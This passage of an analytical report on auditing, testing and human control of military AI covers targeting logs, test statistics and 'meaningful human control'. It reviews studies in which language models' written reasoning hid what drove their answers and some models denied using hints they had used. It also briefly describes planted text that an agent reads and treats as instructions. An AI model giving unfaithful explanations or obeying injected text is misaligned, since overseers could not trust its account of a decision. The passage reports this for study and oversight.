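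The Pentagon may well hold these entries. More than 120 House Democrats asked on 12 March whether AI had identified the school as a target, Air Force Times reported. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, but by late October the Pentagon had not announced when it would publish them.

### Reconstruction is not explanation

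An investigator with the recorded signal and the exact model can rerun the model on the signal and get 0.91 again, provided the log also preserves any random numbers the software used. This reconstructs the event but doesn't explain why this signal scored 0.91 when another weather radar would have scored 0.2. Frameworks often ask for reconstruction and explanation together, and states argued in Geneva in 2026 over whether to keep the words "traceability" and "explainability".

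Reconstructing a decision mostly takes disciplined engineering. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) describes TRACE, a design that makes a robot store the evidence for each decision as it acts. In 500 simulated decision cycles with realistic faults, the system scored 98.1% for decision reconstructability, and the recording added about 0.12 milliseconds per cycle, which looks trivial. Nobody has yet shown this on hardware with real sensors, let alone in a war.

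Explaining a decision is harder than reconstructing it. The common tools for explaining a classifier's output are feature attributions, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to it. They might highlight the pulse interval of the weather radar's signal. The same paper notes that attributions lack the structure needed to rebuild a decision, so they can't replace a log. A more reliable method is to lengthen the pulse interval by 5%, run the model again and see whether the score drops. Such experiments need the original signal and model, so good reconstruction is the first step towards explanation.

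Language models add a newer difficulty because they produce explanations in fluent prose. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven had Anthropic's Claude model embedded in it and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. If such a system gives an officer a paragraph of reasons for striking a building, the audit file can store the paragraph, but storing it does not show whether those reasons had anything to do with the recommendation.

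Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it correctly describes what drove the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break this into four criteria for chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Suppose a model recommends a warehouse because trucks arrive there every night:

- **Causal relevance.** Replacing the claim about trucks with its opposite should change the recommendation. If it doesn't, the claim was decoration.
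- **Causal dependence.** The recommendation should rest on the stated reasons and not on something else, such as an old database label.
- **Completeness.** The text should include every important cause.
- **Soundness.** The steps should meet ordinary standards of reasoning. Barez and colleagues apply this one less strictly, since a model can reason badly and a faithful account would then contain the bad reasoning.

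Models' written reasoning often omits something that influenced their answers. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues review, researchers arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but the written reasoning never mentioned it. In another experiment, researchers put the answer in the question as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models denied seeing a hint that they had demonstrably used.

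*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that models frequently go along with a user's false premise even when they hold the correct information, and produce a plausible rationale for doing so. An officer who asks a model why a school is a military base may therefore get a convincing justification, even if the model has information showing that the building is a school.

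These experiments have limits. The models are old by now, and the tasks were exam questions and puzzles, not intelligence reports. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to reason at length are substantially more faithful than others, although that comparison used only one kind of hint. Barez and colleagues also mention a criticism that hint experiments can exaggerate the problem. But an auditor needs to know whether the explanation of a particular strike is faithful, and a better average doesn't establish that. Developers are also not very cautious about faithfulness. Of 37 papers on autonomous systems that Barez and colleagues examined, 14 based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the written reasoning was genuine.

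So an archived rationale is good evidence of what the officer read, but not of why the software chose the building. Two U.S. Senate bills from 2026 reflect this difference. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require records of target data, decision logic and operator actions detailed enough for a review after an attack, but systems would have to be explainable only "to the greatest extent possible". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would make logging and record retention a condition of deployment for AI that supports lethal targeting, but would give decision-makers information about what important outputs are based on only "to the extent technically feasible". These qualifications are sensible, because a law can require record-keeping but cannot guarantee that researchers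 will find a way to explain a system's outputs.

Weapons reviewers sometimes have to assess systems before the science is settled. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* argues that reviews of learning systems depend critically on whether the software is predictable, explainable and traceable, and that opacity makes it harder to judge whether a weapon will behave lawfully.

### Who examines the records

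According to *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), the evidence a recorder collects automatically is only an input to an audit, which also needs a defined scope, authority, independence and a way to get problems fixed.

Internal assurance staff (test engineers, safety officers and programme reviewers) are usually the first to examine the records. They know the system and have clearance, but they work for the organisation that wants to field it, and that organisation can cut their jobs. Starting in May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational test office from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

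Inspectors general are more independent. The Pentagon's inspector general belongs to the department but also reports to Congress and can investigate individual incidents. However, the law lets the defence secretary halt an inquiry to protect national security, for example if the inquiry would require access to sensitive operational plans.

Legislatures have their own audit offices, and one of them, the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), published the most detailed public guide to auditing AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is an accountability framework with four parts: governance, data, performance and monitoring. It lists questions, procedures and evidence for each practice. To check a classifier, auditors would collect the code, operating parameters, training method and results of tests on extreme inputs, then run test cases themselves to see whether the model performs as the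 agency reported. Under the monitoring part, agencies should decide how much drift (gradual change in the data or the model) they will accept, and document corrections. GAO wrote the framework for every kind of federal agency, so an auditor of the airfield strike would also have to collect the command records.

GAO's work on the Pentagon suggests that much of this evidence would be missing. The department reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* audit of October 2026. GAO asked ten defence organisations about one case each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four said no requirements for their case matched the department's Responsible AI tenets, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs. Findings from ten cases can't be generalised to all 378. Bureaucracy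 Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) reports a broader problem. The office in charge counted completed tasks, such as writing a policy, but had no metrics for whether Responsible AI was being put into practice.

Courts can compel evidence, but few cases reach them. American judges have often treated strikes abroad as a matter for the president and Congress, and the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold documents. A court martial avoids some of these problems, but it happens only if the armed forces decide to prosecute one of their members.

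### What keeps evidence out of the file

Some secrecy is legitimate, because an enemy who learned the munition's threshold and list of radar types could build a better decoy. Schiff's bill therefore opens systems only to relevant Pentagon personnel with the necessary clearance. This protects the information but means the department audits itself.

Secrecy also hides how often things go wrong. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 attack in Barisha, Syria. Maven's image-recognition software detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and a commander called in the attack. The attack killed two farm workers and maimed a third. The public learned of the software's role only in 2026, from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The U.S. military rejected the survivor's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. The number of strikes that Maven has assisted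 remains classified, so outsiders who find mistakes can't calculate an error rate.

Contractors create a second barrier. As GAO notes, a system can be a black box because nobody understands it or because the vendor won't reveal how it works, and only the first is a scientific problem. Participants in a GAO forum wanted agencies to give outside assessors change logs, test results and a copy of the model or its code. It can also be unclear which organisation is responsible for the data. After Minab, a Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, according to 凤凰网. An auditor who could see only Palantir's software, or only the intelligence database, would miss how the two combined. International rules offer little help so far, since *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026)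 finds that the 2026 Geneva framework places few direct obligations on companies.

A munition also destroys its own log when it explodes. Some invented but plausible figures show what might survive. If the munition writes ten entries a second of 200 bytes each, a ten-minute flight produces 1.2 megabytes, which a slow radio link of 16 kilobits per second could carry live. Recording the full radio signal at 100 million samples a second and 4 bytes a sample would produce 240 gigabytes over the same flight, far more than that link could carry.

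A compromise is to send the short log plus one hundredth of a second of the signal that triggered the attack. That sample is 4 megabytes, which takes 32 seconds to send at 1 megabit per second. At 50 metres per second the munition covers 1.6 km in that time, so it could finish sending only if it committed to the dive at least that far from the target. Transmitting also reveals the munition's position, and an enemy can jam the link. A hardened recorder avoids both problems but is of little use unless somebody can reach the wreck.

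At most one of the four layers is lost with the weapon, because the other three stay on the ground. A force that keeps the exact model, settings and launch order can fly an identical munition past a similar weather radar and observe how it behaves. The test won't prove what happened on the day, but it may rule out several explanations. The fact that a weapon is expendable therefore justifies a thin operating log, but not a missing configuration record.

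Civilian rules on traceability are ahead of military ones. According to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), automotive regimes already require end-to-end traceability for vehicle software, while robots and drones have no equivalent requirement. The paper recommends tamper-evident logs of what a drone perceived, decided and did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents also record rejected plans and how retrieved information influenced decisions. For a targeting agent, that would include the buildings it considered and rejected as targets. The doubts about stated reasoning would still apply to these entries, so auditors would have to test them by experiment.

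### The responsibility gap

Auditors look for facts partly so that someone can be held responsible for what happened. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that when truly autonomous weapons are used, nobody may be responsible. He starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. On his account, programmers are not to blame if they disclosed the system's limits, and an autonomous system will by its nature make choices they did not predict. Commanders can't fairly be blamed for acts they could not control, and the machine can't be meaningfully punished because it can't suffer. Sparrow therefore concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

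Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens replied in 2015 that an officer could accept responsibility in advance as a condition of command. This guarantees that the record names a responsible person, but it may also mean punishing someone who did nothing wrong, the unfairness Sparrow objected to.

Marcus Schulzke (2013) would divide responsibility among developers, commanders and civilian leaders according to what each contributed. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) compare weapons with bridges and medicines, for which societies set a tolerable rate of failure. They argue that if a weapon fails more often than that, whoever built, approved or misused it is to blame. If it stays within a justified tolerance, using it can be just even if no one is to blame for a particular death. Rebecca Crootof (2016) proposes making states legally liable to pay for serious harm from autonomous weapons, whether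 or not any individual was at fault.

Schulzke's reply seems right for most real cases, but it depends heavily on records. Sparrow was writing about machines with much more autonomy than a radar-hunting munition. In the airfield case, people chose the training data, the threshold, the boundary and the launch time. In Minab, at least one analyst, an intelligence agency, a contractor and a command staff contributed to the result. The difficulty there is finding out who knew what, which a complete audit file can largely resolve.

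A record can't help someone who had no real chance to do better. The Cove describes an Australian commander who must answer for AI-derived recommendations they neither built nor reviewed, and who has ninety seconds for each decision. A perfect log of those ninety seconds would mainly document how little the commander could have known. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement to the Geneva group, concludes that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. That holds for the person at the screen, but it is too strong for developers and procurement officials, who can be negligent long before anyone launches a weapon.

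If the engineers tested the munition sensibly and the planners checked the map, but the munition still confused two radars, even a full audit will show only that nobody did anything wrong. Under Crootof's proposal, the dead technicians' families would then have a claim against the state, but no individual would be to blame. Part of Sparrow's responsibility gap therefore remains, although ordinary weapons also leave it when a well-made shell malfunctions.

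A record changes what people can claim afterwards. Once an audit has traced the airfield strike to an untested make of weather radar and somebody has passed that finding on, the next commander who sends the same munition over an airfield can no longer call the result unforeseeable. But findings are not always passed on. The 2019 note about Minab, for example, sat in an unconnected system for seven years.

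## Testability: how much a test can prove

The testers in the invented airfield case knew that their data left out one make of weather radar, but not how the munition would treat it. Auditors work back from an event to its causes, whereas testers have to predict from a limited number of trials how a weapon will behave in places where it has never flown.

Such a prediction relies on test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Testing produces data about behaviour under stated conditions, and evaluation compares those data with set criteria. Verification checks a system against its specification, while validation checks it against its intended use. A munition that recognises all eight radar types on its list passes verification, but it may fail validation if the enemy has since bought a ninth type.

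Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented test practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. They say confidence in a fielded system requires a claim about the system, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. They think the argument is usually the weak part for AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps. Even when testers follow every procedure and report accurate results, those results may not support a conclusion about how the system will perform on the battlefield.

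### From specification to fielding

Testers start with the specification, because no test can show that a system has failed a vague requirement. They can't measure whether a munition "reliably identifies air-defence radars", but they can measure whether it "misses no more than 5 in 100 radars of these eight types and attacks no more than 1 in 1,000 civilian emitters, in this terrain and under this much jamming". The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) therefore calls for involving test teams early, to check that the tests a requirement implies are feasible. Even a good specification is not evidence of how the munition behaves, and it can omit something important, such as weather radars.

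In component tests, which come next, engineers run the classifier by itself on labelled recordings. This takes few enough resources to repeat many thousands of times. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI, divides the data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first, tune it on the second and share the third with the testers. They never see the fourth, because developers who have seen the test data tend to fit the model to it, even without meaning to. This hidden set must also include signals unlike those in the training data.

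Such tests measure how often the classifier errs on signals like those in the set. They can't show what the munition does after a wrong label, or how a worn antenna changes the signal. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures of a module may not correlate directly with performance in operations. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) reports that many methods from machine-learning research don't suit government testers in defence programmes, because one organisation builds the model and another tests it. The manual tries to solve this through contracts that give testers access to the training data and the trained model.

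In simulation, engineers put the classifier inside a virtual munition and fly it thousands of times, including in conditions too rare or dangerous for a test range. The results depend on how accurately the simulation represents the world. If its designers left out the airfield's weather radar, a million flights won't show how the classifier responds to it. Testers can supplement simulation with formal methods, which use mathematical proofs to check software. A proof could establish that the guidance program never lets the munition cross the map boundary as long as its position data are correct, but not that a signal comes from a military radar, because nobody can write a complete formula for identifying one.

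Field trials use a real munition and real transmitters, so they expose the effects of heat, vibration and interference that a simulator may get wrong. But a range has few types of radar, safety rules limit what crews can try, and each flight costs money.

In operational tests, ordinary crews use the weapon in a realistic mission against people playing the enemy. The manual requires testers to examine whether users can predict what the system will do and react when it does something unexpected. These tests might reveal that tired crews leave last week's attack threshold in the munition, which no test of the classifier would show. But they can be repeated only a few times, and the crews know that they are in a test.

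Monitoring after fielding is the only stage that produces evidence from real use. The manual calls for a plan that specifies what will trigger a retest, for timely detection of drift in the incoming data, and for ways to return to an earlier software version. But by the time the evidence arrives, people may have died. The evidence is also incomplete because a force at war rarely inspects every place it has hit.

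### What a clean series of trials proves

Suppose a munition completes n trials without a wrongful attack. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of n clean independent trials would be (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

If the true rate were any higher than this, a clean series would occur less than one time in twenty.

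| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 29,956 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A weapon that fails one time in eight could therefore still make twenty perfect flights in front of a minister. At ten trials a day, five days a week, a range would need 60 weeks to complete 2,995 trials and more than 11 years to complete 29,956. A single failure raises the requirement for the 1-in-1,000 claim from 2,995 trials to about 4,740.

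The bound is the highest failure rate that the trials leave plausible, and the actual rate could be far lower. Engineers can often strengthen the case with component tests and knowledge of the design, but then their conclusion also depends on how well that evidence applies to a real flight. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may not be good enough, because a force that fired 5,000 munitions with that rate should expect about five wrongful attacks.

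The formula also assumes the trials are independent. Suppose testers fly 100 munitions a day for 30 days, and all flights on one day share the same weather, transmitters and crew. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 flights provide about as much information as 275 independent ones, so the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Richard and colleagues note that correlated errors can make a result look more certain than it is, even when the measured average is usable.

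### When an enemy chooses the conditions

A failure rate also depends on the mix of conditions in the test, so it predicts performance in war only if those conditions arise there in similar proportions. Some conditions change without anyone trying to make the system fail. For example, a city may install new transmitters, or a unit that trained in summer may fight in winter. Testers can try to anticipate such changes and test a sample of them.

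An enemy is different because it looks for the conditions in which the weapon does worst. Suppose the radar-hunting munition fails on 0.1% of flights in ordinary conditions, but on 50% when a decoy sends out a certain pulse pattern. If the pattern is present in 1% of the trials, the overall failure rate is about 0.6%. Once the enemy discovers the pattern and puts decoys everywhere, the rate rises to 50%, even though the munition hasn't changed and the test report was accurate. More trials with the same mix of conditions would only have measured the 0.6% more precisely.

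Testers appoint people to attack the system. The manual requires tests of survivability and lethality to include data poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from, and evasion, which deceives a finished model. Although a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, a failed one proves much less, because the enemy may have more time, other ideas or a captured munition to experiment on. Testers cannot use the number of failed attacks by one team to calculate a bound on what another team might achieve.

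### Ten factors at five levels

Even without an enemy, the number of conditions to test grows quickly. Ten factors might affect the munition: radar type, pulse pattern, terrain, weather, altitude, distance, jamming, nearby civilian transmitters, sensor wear and the quality of satellite navigation. If each has five levels, there are 5^10 = 9,765,625 combinations. Simulating them all at one second each would take 113 days, while flying them all at ten trials a day would take more than 2,600 years.

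Combinatorial test designs reduce the number of tests needed by covering interactions between only a few factors at a time. In a pairwise design, every level of each factor appears at least once with every level of every other factor. Ten factors at five levels each have 1,125 such pairs, and each test covers 45 of them because it sets all ten factors. A pairwise design needs at least 25 tests, because any two factors have 25 combinations of levels, but several dozen are usually enough. Covering every combination of levels for every three factors takes a few hundred tests.

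Testing conditions in small combinations works well if most faults depend on only a few of them. Richard Kuhn, Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo found in 2004 that this was true of failures in several kinds of conventional software. It may be less true of a learned classifier, whose errors need not follow the factors that engineers have named. A fault might appear only in rain, at low altitude, with a worn sensor, heavy jamming and one radar type. If each of these five factors has five possible values, that combination is one of 3,125, and 45 tests designed to cover pairs would have roughly a 1.4% chance of including it.

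Pairwise tests also miss factors that nobody listed and values between the chosen levels. A design may include each pair only once, which is too few runs to measure the failure rate under those conditions, and a fault that appears on one flight in ten will usually go undetected.

Choosing the levels also takes judgement. Richard and colleagues imagine a planning program that proposes moving two military units, one a maintenance unit and the other protecting the main force, which is due to attack in an hour. A tester might class both proposals as "unit reassignments" and test only the first, although the second could be a disaster.

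### A recogniser that is right 95% of the time

A high score can also mislead when the objects that matter are rare. Suppose a decision-support system examines 10,000 objects, 100 of which are lawful targets, and its recogniser is right 95% of the time on each class:

| | Flagged as a target | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other objects | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
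| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The system flags 590 objects, of which 95, or about 16%, are lawful targets. An officer who hears that the system is "95% accurate" could easily assume that 95% of the flagged objects are lawful targets.

The manual defines recall as the share of real targets that the system finds, here 95%, and precision as the share of its flags that are correct, here 16%. A test plan should report both, because overall accuracy is a poor measure when targets are rare. A program that never flagged anything would classify 99% of these objects correctly.

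Precision depends on how common targets are where people use the system. The same recogniser would have a precision of 95% on a laboratory set with 5,000 targets and 5,000 other objects, but only about 2% in a city with ten targets among 10,000 objects. To reach 90% precision in the original example without losing recall, it would have to correctly classify about 99.9% of the objects that aren't targets.

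A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first's. If two recognisers of this quality had to agree, they would flag about 90 targets and 25 other objects, which raises precision to 78%. But recognisers trained on similar images tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is usually smaller. An attack can also be unlawful even if the label is correct.

### When the system changes after the test

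A test result describes the version tested. Some of the evidence may still apply to the next version, but someone has to explain why. Engineers usually begin with regression testing, which repeats earlier tests on the new version to check whether anything has become worse. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) describes how the Pentagon's rules for software programmes support this with automated data collection and reusable test scripts.

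Component tests and simulations are easy to repeat after each update because computers can run them overnight. Field trials are harder to repeat. If a contractor updates the munition every two weeks and the range completes 50 flights a week, each version gets 100 flights before the next arrives. If none fail, those flights support an upper bound of about 3% on that version's failure rate, and the count restarts with the next version.

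For hand-written software, an engineer can often argue that a change to the radio module doesn't affect target recognition. Retraining a neural network may change parameters that affect every output, so a version that handles weather radars better could do worse on ships. The manual warns that training repeatedly on the same data can produce different models, and it requires testers to consider the effects of compressing a model to fit a smaller processor. If developers keep using the same test set and fixing the failures it reveals, the score eventually overstates how much the system has improved, so independent test data need regular additions.

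A system that learns in use can change without any update. For example, a staff program might remember which proposals officers rejected last month and stop suggesting bridges. Its version number would be the same, but its behaviour would differ somewhat from what testers examined. This breaks the assumption that test evidence still describes the system, which Richard and colleagues call "evidence currency". The simplest response is to freeze the model and clear its memory before each mission, but this discards anything useful it had learned. Alternatively, a force could run a fixed set of tests every week, give the evidence an expiry date and withdraw the program if its behaviour moves outside the range measured earlier. A bad lesson may be difficult to remove, because its effects can persist after someone tries to correct it.

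Swarms add interactions between systems. If each of 20 munitions has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a wrongful attack, the chance of at least one on a mission is about 2%. But munitions that share data don't fail independently. One could misidentify a decoy as a radar and pass the error to the other 19. Two might each leave a target to the other, even though both followed their instructions correctly.

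For these joint failures, a flight by 20 munitions counts as one trial of the swarm. Sixty flights without a joint failure would use the munitions 1,200 times but lower the upper bound on the failure rate only to 4.9% per flight. They would also provide little evidence about a swarm of 200, where 19,900 pairs could interact instead of 190.

### Language models in a headquarters

The gap between military use and available test methods is widest for general-purpose language models. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites the use of Claude through Maven in the Iran war as evidence that AI is now central to American warfighting. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to use AI agents to scan intelligence and present options to commanders, and promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". But the Pentagon's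 2024 manual explicitly excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, and its 2025 guidebook leaves the testing of generative AI to later editions. Testers can borrow from both documents, but neither provides an established procedure for testing such a system.

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so one good answer proves little. Richard and colleagues describe two staffs who give a planning program the same problem and receive different plans. Both plans may be sound. To evaluate the program, testers have to run it many times and measure how much the plans vary. The chance of an error also grows with the length of the task. If each of 50 steps has an independent 99% chance of being right, all 50 will be right only about 60% of the time. Real steps affect one another, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

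An agent also chooses some of its own inputs. Suppose testers change the weather in an exercise and the agent responds by consulting different sensors. If its advice gets worse, they can't easily tell whether the weather or the choice of sensors caused it. An enemy could also put a sentence in a document the agent reads, and the agent might treat that sentence as an instruction. Checking the file's format wouldn't catch this.

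A military plan usually has no answer key, so testers may use another language model as a judge. This is fast and cheap, but Richard and colleagues review studies that give reasons for caution. In one benchmark, no judge did well on every type of task. Rewording the marking instructions changed the verdicts even when the meaning stayed the same. In another study, altering an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Such judges can help testers decide which cases to examine, but their scores are poor grounds for certifying a system.

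Narrow claims are easier to support with tests than broad ones. Nobody can show that an agent "gives good military advice", but engineers could build a separate program that blocks any message to a weapon unless it carries an authorised officer's approval, and test it like ordinary software, whatever the language model writes. Testers can also measure how much the model's output varies within a fixed role, and check each step it takes as well as its final answer.

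These conclusions come mainly from reasoning about how agents work, since Richard and colleagues ran no experiments and most of the literature they used predates military agents. Classified programmes may have better methods, but the Pentagon has published no evidence of any, and its public promise of rigorous testing does not show that they exist.

### The testers and their capacity

Someone independent has to judge all this evidence. In the United States, the armed services run most operational tests, and the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees them. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. DOT&E published the AI test manual in December 2024. Five months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's civilian staff cut to 30 posts.

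Hegseth argued that the office did redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the change would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). In a speech that November he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The trade-off is real, because soldiers who wait years for a better weapon are also in danger. But DOT&E exists to assess operational risk, so a smaller office makes it harder to find out whether the trade was worthwhile.

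GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the effects of the cuts. Civilian posts had recovered to 45 by January 2026. The office's oversight list had held between 237 and 266 programmes for several years, but it fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes left the list because their testing had finished or the Pentagon had cancelled them, so the cuts don't explain the whole decline. Remaining staff said they had more programmes to cover, sometimes in unfamiliar fields. The end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

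Two of the losses are directly relevant to AI weapons. The news site Military Times reported that the office abolished its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, and that staff pointed to gaps in their knowledge of electronic warfare. A reviewer of the radar-hunting munition would need those skills. The office also set up new cyber and space units, so it did not shrink evenly. GAO found an increased risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but found no confirmed case.

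As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route for fielding new equipment. Its staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid tests that the law requires of other programmes. An earlier audit found that the Pentagon's policies for its main weapons programmes largely failed to reflect good practice, such as involving testers early. None of that audit's 13 recommendations had been carried out by August 2026, according to a letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Warren (2026)).

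Outsiders can now see less of the office's work. It issued its annual report for fiscal 2025 in March 2026, but by 31 July it had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. The Pentagon feared that adversaries could use AI to exploit them, according to a Ukrainian news site, 24 Канал (2026). AI makes it easier to combine details scattered across thousands of pages. But the office wrote these reports for the public, and removing decades of them also hides old failures from researchers and legislators. POGO (2026), a watchdog group, has put copies online.

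Congress has tried to protect the office. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for it to do its job, and lawmakers asked for a report on the effects of the cuts. As of May 2026, the Pentagon had missed the report's deadline. In June the office was still working out how many people it needs to handle its workload.

### Whether narrow limits make testing tractable

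Stop Killer Robots doubts that testing can ever be adequate for more complex weapons. *Box IV* (2026), its statement to the Geneva group, argues that realistic simulations can only indicate how "simpler, deterministic" systems will behave. The Pentagon's guidebook partly agrees, conceding that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components because their outputs are hard to predict and small changes in the input can have large effects.

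How much a test can prove depends more on whether the test conditions represent the conditions of use than on whether the system is deterministic. A trained classifier with fixed parameters can give the same answer to the same signal every time and still behave unpredictably on a new one. Testers can measure a system with random behaviour if they know the range of conditions it will face and run enough trials.

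Defenders of testing therefore propose narrow limits on use. Developers of self-driving cars use an "operational design domain", a declared set of roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. A force could similarly restrict the munition to one region, season, altitude band and set of radar types. If such limits fixed six of the ten factors, the 9,765,625 combinations would shrink to 625. Five flights without a failure in each combination, 3,125 in all, would be enough to support the claim that the average failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, if the trials were independent and each combination were equally likely in use.

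The average would still hide differences between combinations of conditions. Five flights without a failure in one combination are compatible with a 45% failure rate there, and the enemy may be able to bring about that combination. A force can decide where and when to launch, but it doesn't control jamming, decoys or where the enemy places its radars. Richard and colleagues similarly argue, about borrowing the method from cars, that a military setting is contested and much harder to describe in advance than a road.

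The reply is therefore convincing only for some weapons. Testers can learn a great deal about a ship's defensive gun that fires only at fast incoming missiles, or about a munition confined to a remote area with few transmitters. A munition for use over a city faces too many combinations of conditions to test, and the enemy can alter too many of them. The argument is weakest for a general-purpose language model. Restricting the model to one task, such as extracting dates and places from reports in a fixed format, makes it testable but gives up much of what commanders want from it.

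Limits also reduce the harm from failures that testing can't rule out. Hardly any weapons programme could afford 29,956 flights, so a claim of 1 in 10,000 will seldom rest on flight trials alone. At the same failure rate, a wrongful dive may destroy only the munition over open sea with no civilian ships nearby, but could kill people over a port.

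## What "meaningful human control" has been taken to mean

Limiting the radar-hunting munition's flight to ten minutes makes the weapon easier to test and gives the crew some control over it, even though they can't recall it. Whether that is enough to count as "meaningful human control" depends on the meaning of the phrase, which campaigners coined in 2013 and governments have argued about ever since.

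The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a reply to the British government. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems "will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note called it "only a small technical step" from an unmanned aircraft that finds a target and reports it to a supervisor to one that fires without asking. According to the note, firing without asking would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed distinction and proportionality.

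The British NGO Article 36, named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, compared the two statements in *Killer Robots* (2013). It argued that a bare promise of human control might not rule anything out, because someone always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission. It asked instead for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with at least three requirements. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects and why any specific object has been suggested as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome. The requirement to know why a target was suggested suits decision-support systems as well as weapons, although most of the later debate was about weapons alone.

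States took up the idea quickly. At the first CCW talks in May 2014, Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*. Others called for human control without mentioning individual attacks. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warned in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* that people could now mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. These demands are very different, because an off switch may give a crew control over a weapon, but control over an attack requires somebody to consider that attack.

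### From a slogan to a list of conditions

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a CNAS primer, considers what the word "meaningful" excludes. It describes a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on, but who knows nothing about the target or the consequences.

Horowitz and Scharre then compared proposed definitions with weapons that people already accept. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group, had called in 2014 for commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that soldiers have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that even a thrown rock cannot be called back. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range depends entirely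 on sensors and computers for information. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that can shoot down incoming missiles without a person approving each shot.

From these cases they drew three components of meaningful control:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
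- Engineers design and test the weapon, and the force trains its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

This definition fits how armed forces fight, but because it is drawn from existing practice, that practice will tend to satisfy it. This makes it hard to use the definition to show that an accepted weapon gives people too little control.

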